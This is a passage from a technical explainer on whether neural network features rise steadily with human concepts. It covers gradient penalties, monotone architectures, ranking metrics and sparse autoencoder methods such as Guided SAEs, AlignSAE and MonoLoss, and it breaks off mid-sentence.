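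One reason uniform samples miss the data is that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional space lies near its edges. If each of 280 inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the chance that a random point has all of them between 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.98²⁸⁰, or about 0.35%. Monteiro and colleagues make the same point with a solid sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, where the fraction of the volume within a distance r of the centre is rⁿ. For n = 280, only 6% of the volume lies within 0.99 of the centre. To correct this, we can multiply each random point by a random λ, which mixes it with the centre and makes the distances from the centre almost evenly spread.

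The second reason is that real inputs have structure. An image with independent random pixels looks like television static and will practically never contain a grey ball on a black background. A flexible network can slope upwards in one region and downwards in another, so a penalty computed on static doesn't guarantee that the network slopes upwards on real images.

A penalty on the training data may not carry over when the data change. Monteiro and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 inputs, 100 of them monotonic, by shifting the test data away from the training data. The share of violations was 19.90% when the penalty was applied at uniform points, 5.57% at training points and 0.42% at mixtures.

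These figures are rates at sampled points, so none of them guarantees monotonicity. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained with a penalty may violate it at other points unless a separate verification step, which can take a lot of computation, rules this out.

### A penalty for variational autoencoders

Monteiro and colleagues also applied the idea to images, where size and colour are not inputs. They used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder outputs a bell curve of plausible values for each latent number instead of a single value.

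Their training data came in pairs, as in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020). The two images in a pair share most of their factors, as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm do, but nobody has to label which factors changed. Locatello and colleagues proved that such pairs can be enough for disentanglement. They assume that the factors are continuous and independent, that a smooth, invertible function turns them into images, that a known number of factors changes in each pair, and that the set of shared factors varies enough from pair to pair to single out each factor. Any model that meets these conditions and matches the distribution of pairs exactly has one latent number for each factor, and a one-to-one map relates the two.

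If a factor ranges over an interval, this map is continuous and never repeats a value, so it must be monotonic. The theorem therefore rules out the scrambled feature for continuous factors. But it doesn't determine the direction, so the latent number for size may fall as objects grow. Training also departs from the theory, because the data are finite and a VAE doesn't match the distribution exactly.

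In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, exactly one factor differs in each pair. One step of training works as follows.

1. Take two images that differ in one factor, such as the same room with a green floor and with a yellow one.
2. Encode both images. Each latent number now has two bell curves, one per image. Assign the changed factor to the latent number whose two curves differ most, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
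3. For every other latent number, replace the two curves with their average, so that the images share it. Decode both images and train the network to reproduce the originals.
4. Measure how the reconstruction of the first image, x̂₁, responds to each latent number zₖ by computing

   L(k) = ∂MSE(x̂₁, x₂) / ∂zₖ,

   where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of x̂₁ and those of the second image, x₂. If L(k) is positive, raising zₖ makes the first image less like the second.
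5. Let y be the latent number from step 2 and μ a constant. Compute

   −log( exp(L(y)/μ) / Σₖ exp(L(k)/μ) ),

   repeat with the two images swapped, and average the results to get the penalty.

The formula in step 5 is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with the latent numbers as the classes and the assigned number as the correct class. The penalty is low when raising the assigned number increases the difference between the images more than raising any other number does.

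These steps don't specify which image has more of the factor, and swapping the images leaves the penalty unchanged, so the direction of the order is unsupervised. If the factor is size, someone would have to look at the decoder's output or label at least one pair to find out whether a higher number means a larger object.

It's also unclear why the penalty should produce an order at all. Suppose each image is a single pixel whose brightness equals the assigned latent number, so the squared difference is (z₁ − z₂)². Its derivative is 2(z₁ − z₂) for the first image and 2(z₂ − z₁) for the second. One is always the negative of the other, because raising the lower number brings the images together while raising the higher one moves them apart. If z₁ and z₂ differ by 0.5, μ is 1, and there is one other latent number with no effect on the image, the penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a decoder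 that ignores both latent numbers. In this case the penalty is slightly lower when the assigned latent number does nothing, and only the reconstruction error keeps it in use. A real decoder is far from linear, so this example doesn't show that the penalty is useless, but it leaves unexplained how the penalty would produce an order.

Monteiro and colleagues tested the result on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 images of objects in a coloured room that vary in six factors, including floor colour. They encoded an image, replaced the latent number for floor colour with each of 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, decoded each version, and checked whether the floor colours came out in order of hue. The colours were in order in 89.44% of sequences with the penalty and in none without it. The ordinary VAE produced sequences such as green, yellow and green again.

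This is a large difference, though the test is strict. One colour out of place is presumably enough to fail a sequence, so the ordinary VAE could score 0% and still have some order. Hue is also circular, so it can increase only from some chosen starting colour. The object's shape changed in a regular order too, from sphere to cylinder to cube, but shapes have no natural order to compare this with. Size does have a natural order, but Monteiro and colleagues show only sample images for it and give no score.

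The test also covers only the decoder, and leaves open whether the encoder assigns steadily rising numbers to photographs of floors arranged by hue.

### Outputs that increase with features

Other methods make a network's output monotonic in its features. Monteiro and colleagues' *group monotonic classifier* divides the units of a late layer into equal groups, one per class. For example, the score for "ship" should rise with every unit in the ship group. During training, they sum the score's derivatives with respect to the units in each group and use a cross-entropy loss to push the correct group's sum above the others.

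To test this, they ignored the network's actual output and chose the class whose group had the highest total activation.

| Accuracy | Actual output | Highest total activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 95.46% | 16.35% |
| CIFAR-10, group monotonic | 95.64% | 94.95% |
| ImageNet, standard network | 75.85% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet, group monotonic | 76.50% | 72.52% |

CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet 1,000, so guessing would give 10% and 0.1%. The low figures for the standard networks are expected because nothing in their training links a group to a class. The high figures show that each group came to respond to its class, without reducing accuracy. They are only indirect evidence of monotonicity because they measure which group is most active, not how the score changes when one unit's activation rises. The penalty uses a sum of derivatives, which can be positive even when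 some of the derivatives are negative. For example, derivatives of 5, −1 and −1 add up to 3, although the score falls when either of the last two units' activations rises.

Checking whether the activation was spread over many groups also helped to detect images altered to fool the network. Detection on CIFAR-10 improved from 67% to 79%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. But a ship group indicates the presence of a ship, which has no obvious degree.

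MonoNet replaces the penalty with a guarantee. In an ordinary layer with weights W and activation function σ, the derivative of output i with respect to input j is

σ′(…) · Wᵢⱼ.

The usual activation functions σ never decrease, so σ′ is never negative, and the sign of the derivative depends only on the weight. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez replace each weight Wᵢⱼ with exp(Wᵢⱼ), which is always positive. By the chain rule, the outputs of a stack of such layers never decrease when an input increases, whatever values training gives to W.

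Some features should lower an output, so MonoNet also multiplies each feature by a learned number α and each output by a learned number β. The sign of αβ determines whether the output rises or falls with the feature. With several outputs, this can't provide every combination of directions, although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend it to. If one feature raises both outputs A and B, their β values have the same sign, so no other feature can raise A while lowering B.

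They used the guarantee to investigate why a network had misclassified a handwritten 5 as a 3. They found a hidden feature that raises the score for 3, then an image filter that raises that feature, and then the part of the image that activated the filter. They warn that editing this part would have unpredictable effects, because the output is not monotonic in the pixels. In a later version, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose explaining the unconstrained layers separately, after training.

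*MonoCon* attaches a small network with squared, and therefore nonnegative, weights to a pretrained encoder, then trains both together with the supervised contrastive loss. Before the embedding is scaled to a standard length, each of its coordinates is monotonic in every encoder output. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, 14 dimensions accounted for 99% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 125 for the encoder alone. With an attached network of the same size but unconstrained weights, it took 78 dimensions, so most of the compression came from the constraint. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less.

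*MonoCon* calls its embeddings disentangled because their entries correlate strongly within groups and weakly between them. But correlations across a dataset don't show how the entries respond when only one factor changes.

| Method | What is monotonic | In what | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input derivatives | The output | Chosen inputs | Near the points sampled in training |
| VAE penalty | The hue in the generated image | A latent number | In 89% of test sequences, direction unsupervised |
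| Group monotonic classifier | The score for a class | The units in that class's group | Encouraged on training images |
| MonoNet | The output | Features in a chosen hidden layer | Guaranteed, direction learned |
| MonoCon | Each number in the embedding | Each number from the encoder | Guaranteed |

Only the penalty on input derivatives could make a feature monotonic in a concept, and only if the concept is one of the inputs.

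### The missing input coordinate

Monteiro and colleagues list several ways to guarantee that a network's output is monotonic in a chosen input, including non-negative weights, interpolation between values on a grid, and integrals of an always-positive function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that non-negative weights combined with convex activation functions, such as the common ReLU, can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Given a ball's radius, such a network could approximate the ball's area but not the logarithm of the radius. The paper proves that networks can approximate any monotonic function if successive layers alternate between activation functions that level off on the left and ones that level off on the right.

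A certificate instead proves, after training, that a particular network is monotonic throughout some region. Monotone architectures and certificates both guarantee that if one input rises while the others stay fixed, the output doesn't fall. This is the guarantee we want when the concept is itself an input, such as an applicant's years of experience. It doesn't directly cover the size of a ball in an image or the politeness of a text, because no single input represents either concept.

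To see what is missing, let G(c, s) be the image of a ball with radius c and other factors s. By the chain rule, the feature changes with the radius at the rate

∂f/∂c = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂Gᵢ/∂c),

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A monotone architecture guarantees that every ∂f/∂xᵢ is at least zero. It has no control over ∂Gᵢ/∂c, which describes how the world turns a larger ball into different pixels. If a striped ball grows on a grey background, its edge brightens some pixels and darkens others. The sum can then have either sign.

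Text suits these methods less well. A language model receives each token as an index into its vocabulary, and raising the index from 512 to 513 replaces the token with an unrelated one. The model then converts each token into a vector, but raising one number in that vector usually produces a vector that corresponds to no token.

Placing monotone layers after an unconstrained encoder doesn't guarantee a monotonic feature, because the encoder's output may not increase with the concept. If the encoder produces the scrambled feature, every increasing function of it has the same scrambled order. Several scrambled features might combine into a monotonic one, but the architecture doesn't ensure this.

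To guarantee that a feature rises with a concept, a researcher needs something that connects the concept to the input, such as a trusted generator. Suppose a program G draws balls, where c sets the radius and s sets the other properties of the image. The feature's value, f(G(c, s)), is then a function of the radius, so the researcher could penalise negative derivatives with respect to c or try to certify that there are none for any radius from 10 to 50 pixels. The result would cover only images that the program can draw. If G is itself a trained network, the researcher must also show that c controls size and nothing else, which is a monotonicity claim about another network.

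The other option is to test the feature on a sample of controlled pairs, which gives a statistical guarantee. If the true rate of ordering errors is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A feature that orders all 3,000 pairs correctly therefore has an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for pairs from the same source and doesn't apply to inputs that the source rarely or never produces.

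### Work that narrows the gap

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, obtain guarantees from a trained generator. The generator contains a layer with explicit numbers for concepts, 15 for birds in one dataset and 18 for everyday objects and animals in another, and they keep its weights fixed while testing classifiers on its images. To certify a prediction, they add random noise of size σ to the generator's input many times and take the classifier's most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the most common answer stays the same for every change to the generator's input smaller than

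(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.13. A second certificate covers switching a number of concepts on or off.

These certificates establish stability, which is different from monotonicity. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable. But the certificates show that it is possible to prove properties of a classifier's response to concepts once a generator supplies the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues present the generator as an experimental tool and claim no universal guarantee.

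A second approach tries to recover the coordinates from data. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) first use causal representation learning to recover the variables that generated the data, then use a small number of labels to match those variables to human concepts. They give guarantees on the correctness of the learned concepts and the number of labels needed, without requiring interventions on the concepts. Labels can also supply the direction that unlabelled pairs leave undetermined. The guarantees depend on the first stage recovering the right variables. The authors tested the method on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

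In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define a concept's meaning by the transformations that a person judges to increase it, such as enlarging an apple, and require the model's score to rise under each one. When nobody can perform the transformation, they take any two objects that a person has ranked and treat the higher-ranked one as the transformed version of the other. Since the two objects can also differ in other ways, the model's scores must in effect order all pairs as the person does.

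They enforce it in two ways. The first is a loss that penalises misordered pairs. In their controlled experiments, this worked only approximately and only on data like the training data, much as Monteiro and colleagues had found for gradient penalties. The second builds the order into a linear score θ·z, where z is the model's representation of an object. Let each row of a matrix D be the representation of the higher-ranked object in a pair minus that of the lower-ranked one. They then compute

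θ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ + εI)⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones and ε is a small positive number. This makes the score of the higher-ranked object exceed that of the other by approximately 1 in every pair, provided that the rows of D are linearly independent.

The condition excludes many natural sets of pairs. If three balls rank A below B below C, the difference between C and A is the sum of the other two differences, so the three rows are not independent. The formula then gives a compromise, with differences of about 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. The order is still correct here, but the guarantee no longer applies.

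Barbiero and colleagues report that building in the order guarantees it by design, even on data unlike the training data. This is true for movement along θ, which raises a linear score by the same amount everywhere, but it doesn't ensure that a larger ball has a higher score. For example, if z contains the radius in tens of pixels and the brightness, the only training pair might rank a ball of radius 30 and brightness 0.9 above one of radius 20 and brightness 0.3. The formula then gives weights of about 0.74 and 0.44, which separate the pair's scores by 1. With these weights, a new ball of radius 25 and brightness 0.9 scores about 2.2, while a larger one of radius 28 and brightness 0.1 scores about 2.1. More varied pairs would reduce the weight on brightness, but the guarantee for new balls would then come from the choice of pairs and not from the architecture.

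Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether existing models that handle images and text could provide the rankings. They added increasing amounts of red to copies of an image of a handwritten digit and compared the copies in pairs. CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 all made substantial ordering errors, and the answers of Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes depended on which image came first. Yet Moondream2's image encoder contained the right information, because using it to match each test image to the nearest of a series of reference images sorted by redness gave a perfect ranking. A few ordered examples can therefore replace the missing coordinate when redness is all that varies, but the test doesn't show whether the ranking would stay correct if the digit or background changed.

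## Measuring monotonicity, and what sparse autoencoder features show

Researchers can rarely check a feature on every possible pair of inputs, so they test it on a sample and use a single number to summarize how well it follows the concept. Several such measures are in common use, and which of two features scores better can depend on the measure.

### Four measures on five balls

Suppose five equally bright balls have radii of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pixels, and a feature gives them the values 1, 2, 6, 5 and 4.

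The simplest measure is the *share of misordered pairs*. The feature's value falls from 6 to 5 to 4 over the three largest balls, so three of the ten pairs formed by the five balls are misordered, a share of 30%.

*Kendall's rank correlation* is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of misordered ones, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a perfectly reversed one, and 0 on average for a random one.

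*Spearman's rank correlation* compares ranks. If no two values are equal, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's rank by concept and its rank by feature. The feature's values have ranks 1, 2, 5, 4 and 3, so the differences are 0, 0, 2, 0 and −2, and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

The *best increasing fit*, also called isotonic regression, is the sequence closest to the feature's values that never falls. To find it, we replace neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. If the values are 1, 2, 6, 5, 4, the last three all become 5, and the fit is 1, 2, 5, 5, 5. The squared errors sum to 2, and the squared distances of the original values from their mean sum to 17.2, so the fit leaves 12% of the variation unexplained.

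The table compares this feature with three others, including the scrambled feature from earlier sections.

| Values from smallest to largest ball | Misordered pairs | Kendall | Spearman | Left by best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 5, 4 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1, 2, 5.2, 5.1, 5 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 47% |
| 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 (scrambled) | 40% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 65% |

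The feature in the second row is almost flat over the three largest balls, and a little noise could have caused its dips. The rank measures don't depend on the size of a dip, so only the best fit distinguishes this feature from the one above. In the third row, one ball is far out of place. Spearman's correlation is lower there because it squares the differences in rank.

Even the scrambled feature has positive correlations. With only five balls this means little, since a random order would have four or fewer misordered pairs 41% of the time.

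How we count ties matters because an SAE latent is zero on most inputs. A latent with values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 has no misordered pairs, and the best fit leaves no error, yet its values don't tell the four smaller balls apart. Counting each tied pair as half an error gives this latent an error rate of 30%.

### The choice of pairs

The same measure can test different definitions of monotonicity, depending on the inputs. For example, the sum of the pixel values on a black background orders every controlled pair correctly, so its error rate on those pairs is zero.

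For ranked pairs, suppose radius and brightness are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges. The sum is proportional to brightness times the square of the radius, so two balls with radii r₁ > r₂ are in the wrong order when the larger ball's brightness is less than (r₂/r₁)² times the smaller ball's. This has probability (r₂/r₁)²/2, which averages 23% over radii from 10 to 50 pixels.

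If we instead average the sum over all brightnesses at each radius and then rank the averages, both correlations are exactly 1. A correlation computed on averages can therefore be perfect even when the feature misorders almost a quarter of individual pairs.

The error rate on ranked pairs also depends on the range of the concept. It rises from 23% to 43% if all the radii lie between 40 and 50 pixels, because differences in size are then small compared with differences in brightness. Error rates for two features are comparable only if both were measured on the same kind of pairs.

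### When a test finds no errors

A test without errors sets only an upper limit on the error rate, and only for pairs from the same source. For a large number n of independent pairs, that limit is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so a feature that orders all 1,000 pairs in a test correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 0.3%.

The pairs must be independent. A researcher can form 1,035 pairs from 46 photographs, but each photograph appears in 45 of them. If each photograph is used only once, there are just 23 pairs, and getting all 23 right only shows that the error rate is below 12%.

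### AUROC and degree

For concepts with present-or-absent labels, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, we classify an input as having the concept if its feature value is above a threshold. As we lower the threshold, we plot the share of inputs with the concept that are above it (vertical axis) against the share of inputs without the concept that are above it (horizontal axis).

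The area under this curve is the share of pairs of inputs, one with the concept and one without, that the feature orders correctly. Each time the threshold passes an input without the concept, the curve moves right and adds a thin strip to the area. The strip's height is the share of inputs with the concept that are already above the threshold, and so ranked above the input just passed. The total area is the average of these heights.

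For example, suppose a feature has values of 9, 6 and 4 on three polite emails, and 5 and 1 on two impolite ones. Of the six pairs of a polite and an impolite email, the polite email has the higher value in five (all except 4 and 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

The calculation excludes pairs of emails that are both polite or both impolite. Suppose six emails have politeness scores from 1 to 6, and we label those scoring 4 or higher as polite.

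| Politeness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Feature | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the feature falls as politeness rises within each group and misorders 6 of the 15 pairs. With many emails, a feature with an AUROC of 1 could misorder almost half of all pairs.

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) reports a typical result of this kind. In the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B, the best single SAE latent separated entities the model knows from those it doesn't with an AUROC of 0.814. A linear probe reached 0.887, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between the two. A model can also know some entities better than others, and the latent's score doesn't show whether its activation increases with this degree of knowledge.

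### DCI with a linear regressor

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores for a whole set of features. Computing them requires inputs whose true factors are known, such as computer-drawn balls. A researcher uses these inputs to train a regressor that predicts each factor from all the features.

Informativeness is the accuracy of these predictions. The other two scores come from how heavily each prediction relies on each feature. Disentanglement is high if a feature matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if only one feature matters for a factor. With two factors, the disentanglement score of a feature is

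1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of the feature's importance that belongs to the first factor. A feature with 90% of its importance for size and 10% for brightness scores 0.53, and one that matters only for size scores 1.

A flexible regressor could learn to recover the radius from the scrambled feature, since each of the feature's five values corresponds to one radius. All three scores would then be high. A linear regressor predicts the radius well only if the radius is close to a weighted sum of the features. Given only the scrambled feature, it explains 9% of the variation in radius.

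But a linear regressor tests how well a straight line fits, which is different from testing whether the order is right. A feature that increases tenfold with every step, from 1 to 10,000, orders the five balls perfectly, but a linear regressor explains only 58% of the variation in radius from it. The regressor explains 77% from the feature with values 1, 2, 5.2, 5.1 and 5, even though that feature misorders three pairs. The weight's sign shows whether the feature mostly rises or falls, but the importance scores usually use the weight's absolute value, which discards the sign.

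### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders can violate monotonicity through *feature absorption*. For example, a latent may activate on most words that start with L but not on "lion", because a more specific latent for "lion" represents the first letter instead.

Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. The activations are f₁ for "lamp" and f₁ + f₂ for "lion". An SAE computes each latent by taking the dot product of the activations with its encoder direction e and replacing negative results with zero. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent by its decoder direction d and adding up the results.

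With e₁ = d₁ = f₁ and e₂ = d₂ = f₂, both latents equal 1 on "lion", and the reconstruction is perfect. But the SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well with

e₁ = f₁ − δ·f₂ and d₂ = f₂ + δ·f₁,

for any δ between 0 and 1. On "lion", the first latent is now 1 − δ and the second is still 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δ·f₁) = f₁ + f₂.

On "lamp", nothing changes, because f₂ is absent.

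The sparsity penalty depends on δ, while the reconstruction error does not. A common penalty is the sum of the latents, which on "lion" falls from 2 to 2 − δ. It is lowest at δ = 1, where the first latent is zero. Many SAEs fix the length of the decoder directions at 1, so the second latent has to grow to √(1 + δ²). Absorption still lowers the penalty in these SAEs, from 2 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Other SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of their sum. In those, absorption has no benefit until δ reaches 1, when "lion" needs one active latent instead of two.

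This works because every occurrence of "lion" starts with L. If f₂ sometimes occurred without f₁, the second latent would wrongly add f₁ to the reconstruction in those cases.

At δ = 1, the latent for "starts with L" has the same value on "lion" as on "table", so the ordering does not hold across all pairs. At smaller values of δ, "lion" still scores higher, so the ordering holds for this present-or-absent concept.

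Absorption disrupts a graded concept more easily. Suppose the activations for a ball are c·f₁ + h·f₂, where c is the radius in tens of pixels and h is 3 for the ball of radius 50, which nearly fills the frame, and 0 for the others. With δ = 1, the size latent is c − h, so its values for the balls of radius 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. The largest ball therefore has a lower value than the balls of radius 30 and 40. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sum of the latents on the largest ball is lower than without absorption (6.2 instead of 8, with decoder directions of length 1).

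The network's own activations still contain the order. A probe that reads them along f₁ gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so does the sum of the size latent and h. This kind of failure therefore shows that one latent measures size poorly, but not that the model represents size badly.

Absorption is easy to miss with the measures above. A latent that is active on 95% of words starting with L, and on no other words, still has an AUROC of 0.975. If "lion" makes up one in 10,000 of the L-words in a test, a sample of 1,000 pairs has a 90% chance of omitting it.

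### Guided SAEs

An ordinary SAE learns its latents without labels, so there may be no single latent for a concept that a researcher cares about. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one latent for each chosen concept and train it with labels. They call the result a Guided SAE. To the usual reconstruction loss they add

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f),

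where f is the reserved latent's value on a token, between 0 and 1, and y is the label.

Guided SAEs were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, using three datasets. One contains toxic and non-toxic text, another pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern equivalents, and the third marks 24 kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers. When a dataset had no labels for individual tokens, every token received the label of its whole text.

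The toxicity data originally had scores from 0 to 1, but Härle and colleagues converted them to binary labels with a threshold of 0.5. A text with a score of 0.51 therefore has the same target as one with 0.99. The loss didn't require binary labels, since it is lowest at f = y for any label y between 0 and 1. Using the original scores would have trained the latent to follow them.

Even then, the score might not measure severity. Härle and colleagues scored model-generated text with the Perspective API. According to the tool's documentation, a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the text as toxic. So a mild insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a vicious one that many readers miss.

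They also introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which combines three quantities for each concept:

- *Capacity* is the accuracy of the best rule that uses a single latent and a threshold to decide whether the concept is present.
- *Local disentanglement* is twice the drop in accuracy when that latent is no longer available. If the concept has leaked into other latents, the drop is small.
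- *Global disentanglement* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding further latents to the best one.

The FMS is the capacity times the average of the two disentanglement scores. For toxicity, the Guided SAE has a capacity of 0.78 and disentanglement scores of 0.14 and 0.80, so its FMS is 0.78 × 0.47 = 0.37.

| | Capacity, ordinary SAE | Capacity, Guided SAE | FMS, ordinary SAE | FMS, Guided SAE |
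|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespeare | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Personal information | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

An ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of the Guided SAE's single latent. Toxicity improved least, and Härle and colleagues suggest that it is a more complex concept that may need splitting into parts such as hate speech and profanity. In their examples, the reserved latent is active throughout toxic texts, while the second-best latent is active only on swear words.

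The FMS can detect some cases of absorption, because a latent that doesn't activate on part of a concept has lower capacity, and adding other latents improves accuracy more. But the FMS is based only on how accurately latents distinguish the presence of a concept from its absence. The reversed politeness feature in the AUROC example would have a perfect capacity, because a threshold between 3 and 4 separates the two groups.

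Härle and colleagues also report the rank-biserial correlation between latent values and labels, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. It averaged 0.59 for Guided SAEs and 0.18 for ordinary ones, so the Guided SAE ordered about 80% of present-absent pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the ordinary SAE. This is a large improvement in detecting whether a concept is present, but it does not show whether the toxicity latent is higher on a threat than on a mild insult. The training labels did not directly require it to be.

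### AlignSAE

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reserves latents for chosen concepts, but trains the SAE in two stages. The SAE first learns to reconstruct activations without labels. The second stage adds losses that tie each concept to its own latent, called a slot, and reduce the correlation between the slots and the remaining latents.

The concepts in their main experiment are six types of question about invented people, such as where someone was born or who employs them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on biographies of 1,000 such people and gave the SAE six slots and 10,000 free latents. These concepts don't vary by degree, because a question is either about a birthplace or not.

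The loss that ties concepts to slots is the cross-entropy of a softmax,

−log( exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ),

where zₖ is the slot for the correct type and the sum runs over all six slots. Adding the same number to every slot leaves this loss unchanged. It therefore trains the correct slot to be higher than the other slots on the same question, and says nothing directly about how one slot should compare across questions.

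The main measure has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues count how often the correct slot has the highest value. In the middle layer that worked best, it did so for 100% of new questions in familiar wording and 91.2% of questions in wording that hadn't appeared in training. Guessing would give 17%.

| | Birthplace slot | Employer slot |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a birthplace | 2 | 1 |
| Question about an employer | 3 | 4 |

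In this invented example, the correct slot has the highest value both times, so the accuracy is 100%. But the birthplace slot is higher on the question about an employer than on the question about a birthplace, so ranking the two questions by that slot alone would put them in the wrong order and give an AUROC of 0. A slot can therefore fail even to separate presence from absence when accuracy at choosing between slots is perfect. The other losses make such an extreme case unlikely, since the sparsity penalty favours low values for slots that aren't needed.

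Yang and colleagues also compared the SAEs by *mutual information gap*, which is how much more information the best latent carries about a concept than the second-best. They report that the ordinary SAE's gap was zero for all six concepts in the main experiment. Elsewhere, when the ordinary SAE's gap was above zero, AlignSAE's was at least nine times as large. This measure also ignores order. Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one reshuffling of a feature's values, so the scrambled feature would score as well as the radius.

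Order could matter if the method is extended to other concepts. Yang and colleagues describe it as suited to discrete, well-defined concepts and leave fuzzier ones to future work.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) does use graded information in its training data, though only indirectly. "Sparse" refers to the small number of labels, not to a sparse autoencoder. The model is a small autoencoder that compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers, scales these to form a vector v of length 1, and then reconstructs the colour.

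Fraser and Wielopolski choose a direction a for "red" before training. For every colour with the label "red", they add the loss 1 − v·a, which is zero when the colour's vector v points exactly along a. A separate loss spreads different colours apart. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label.

The labels are present-or-absent, but their frequency depends on the colour. The probability that a sample gets the label is

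0.08 × (r(1 − g/2 − b/2))⁸,

where r, g and b are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1. This is 8% for pure red, 0.8% for an orange with g = 0.5, and 0.03% for a dark red with r = 0.5. Purer reds are therefore pulled towards the chosen direction more often.

The model could in principle learn degrees of redness from the frequency of labels, much as raters' disagreements can reveal differences in degree. But the loss for a labelled orange is lowest at the same point as the loss for a labelled red, with v along a, so this loss doesn't require orange to stay further away. Any order must come from the balance with the other losses, which require different vectors for orange and red so that the decoder can tell them apart.

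Fraser and Wielopolski's test comes closer to testing degree than the tests of Guided SAEs and AlignSAE do. They removed the part of v that points along a and measured how badly the model then reconstructed each colour. If the decoder is roughly linear, the error grows with the square of the size of the part they removed. They compared the errors with each colour's similarity to pure red, calculated from hue, saturation and brightness. Similarity raised to a power explained 95% of the variation in the errors, give or take 2 percentage points between training runs.

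This suggests that v·a rises with redness across a range of colours, which a test of presence alone couldn't show. The evidence is indirect, because the error also depends on the decoder. Even with a fit of 95%, some pairs of similar colours could be misordered. The similarity formula also combines several factors, so the result doesn't establish what happens when only one of them changes.

The test is also uninformative about colours far from red. Removing the red component left cyan intact, but when Fraser and Wielopolski instead set all the weights for that dimension to zero, the errors for cyan and red were about equally large. Cyan therefore seems to lie at the opposite end of the axis from red, where the first test detects no differences between colours.

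Even this evidence comes from a toy problem with three numbers as input. Fraser and Wielopolski caution that concepts in language are harder, because their similarity depends on context and their labels are subjective.

### MonoLoss

*MonoLoss* trains latents without concept labels, using only how similar images are to each other. A frozen vision model supplies the similarities. If aₙ is a latent's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, the latent's score is

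Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of images. This is the average similarity between images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly. The loss is 1 minus the average score of the active latents.

The score does not account for which image has more of a concept. Suppose three images show a small, a medium and a large ball, with a similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring sizes and 0.7 between the smallest and largest. A latent with activations 0, 0.5 and 1 scores 0.9, because only the medium and large balls activate it. The reverse order, 1, 0.5 and 0, also scores 0.9, and so does 0, 1 and 0.5, which peaks at the medium ball.

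The loss can even work against a graded response. Suppose two photographs of broad grins have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a faint smile has a similarity of 0.6 to each. A fourth photograph, of a neutral face, doesn't activate the latent. If the latent is 1 on the grins and 0.5 on the faint smile, its score is

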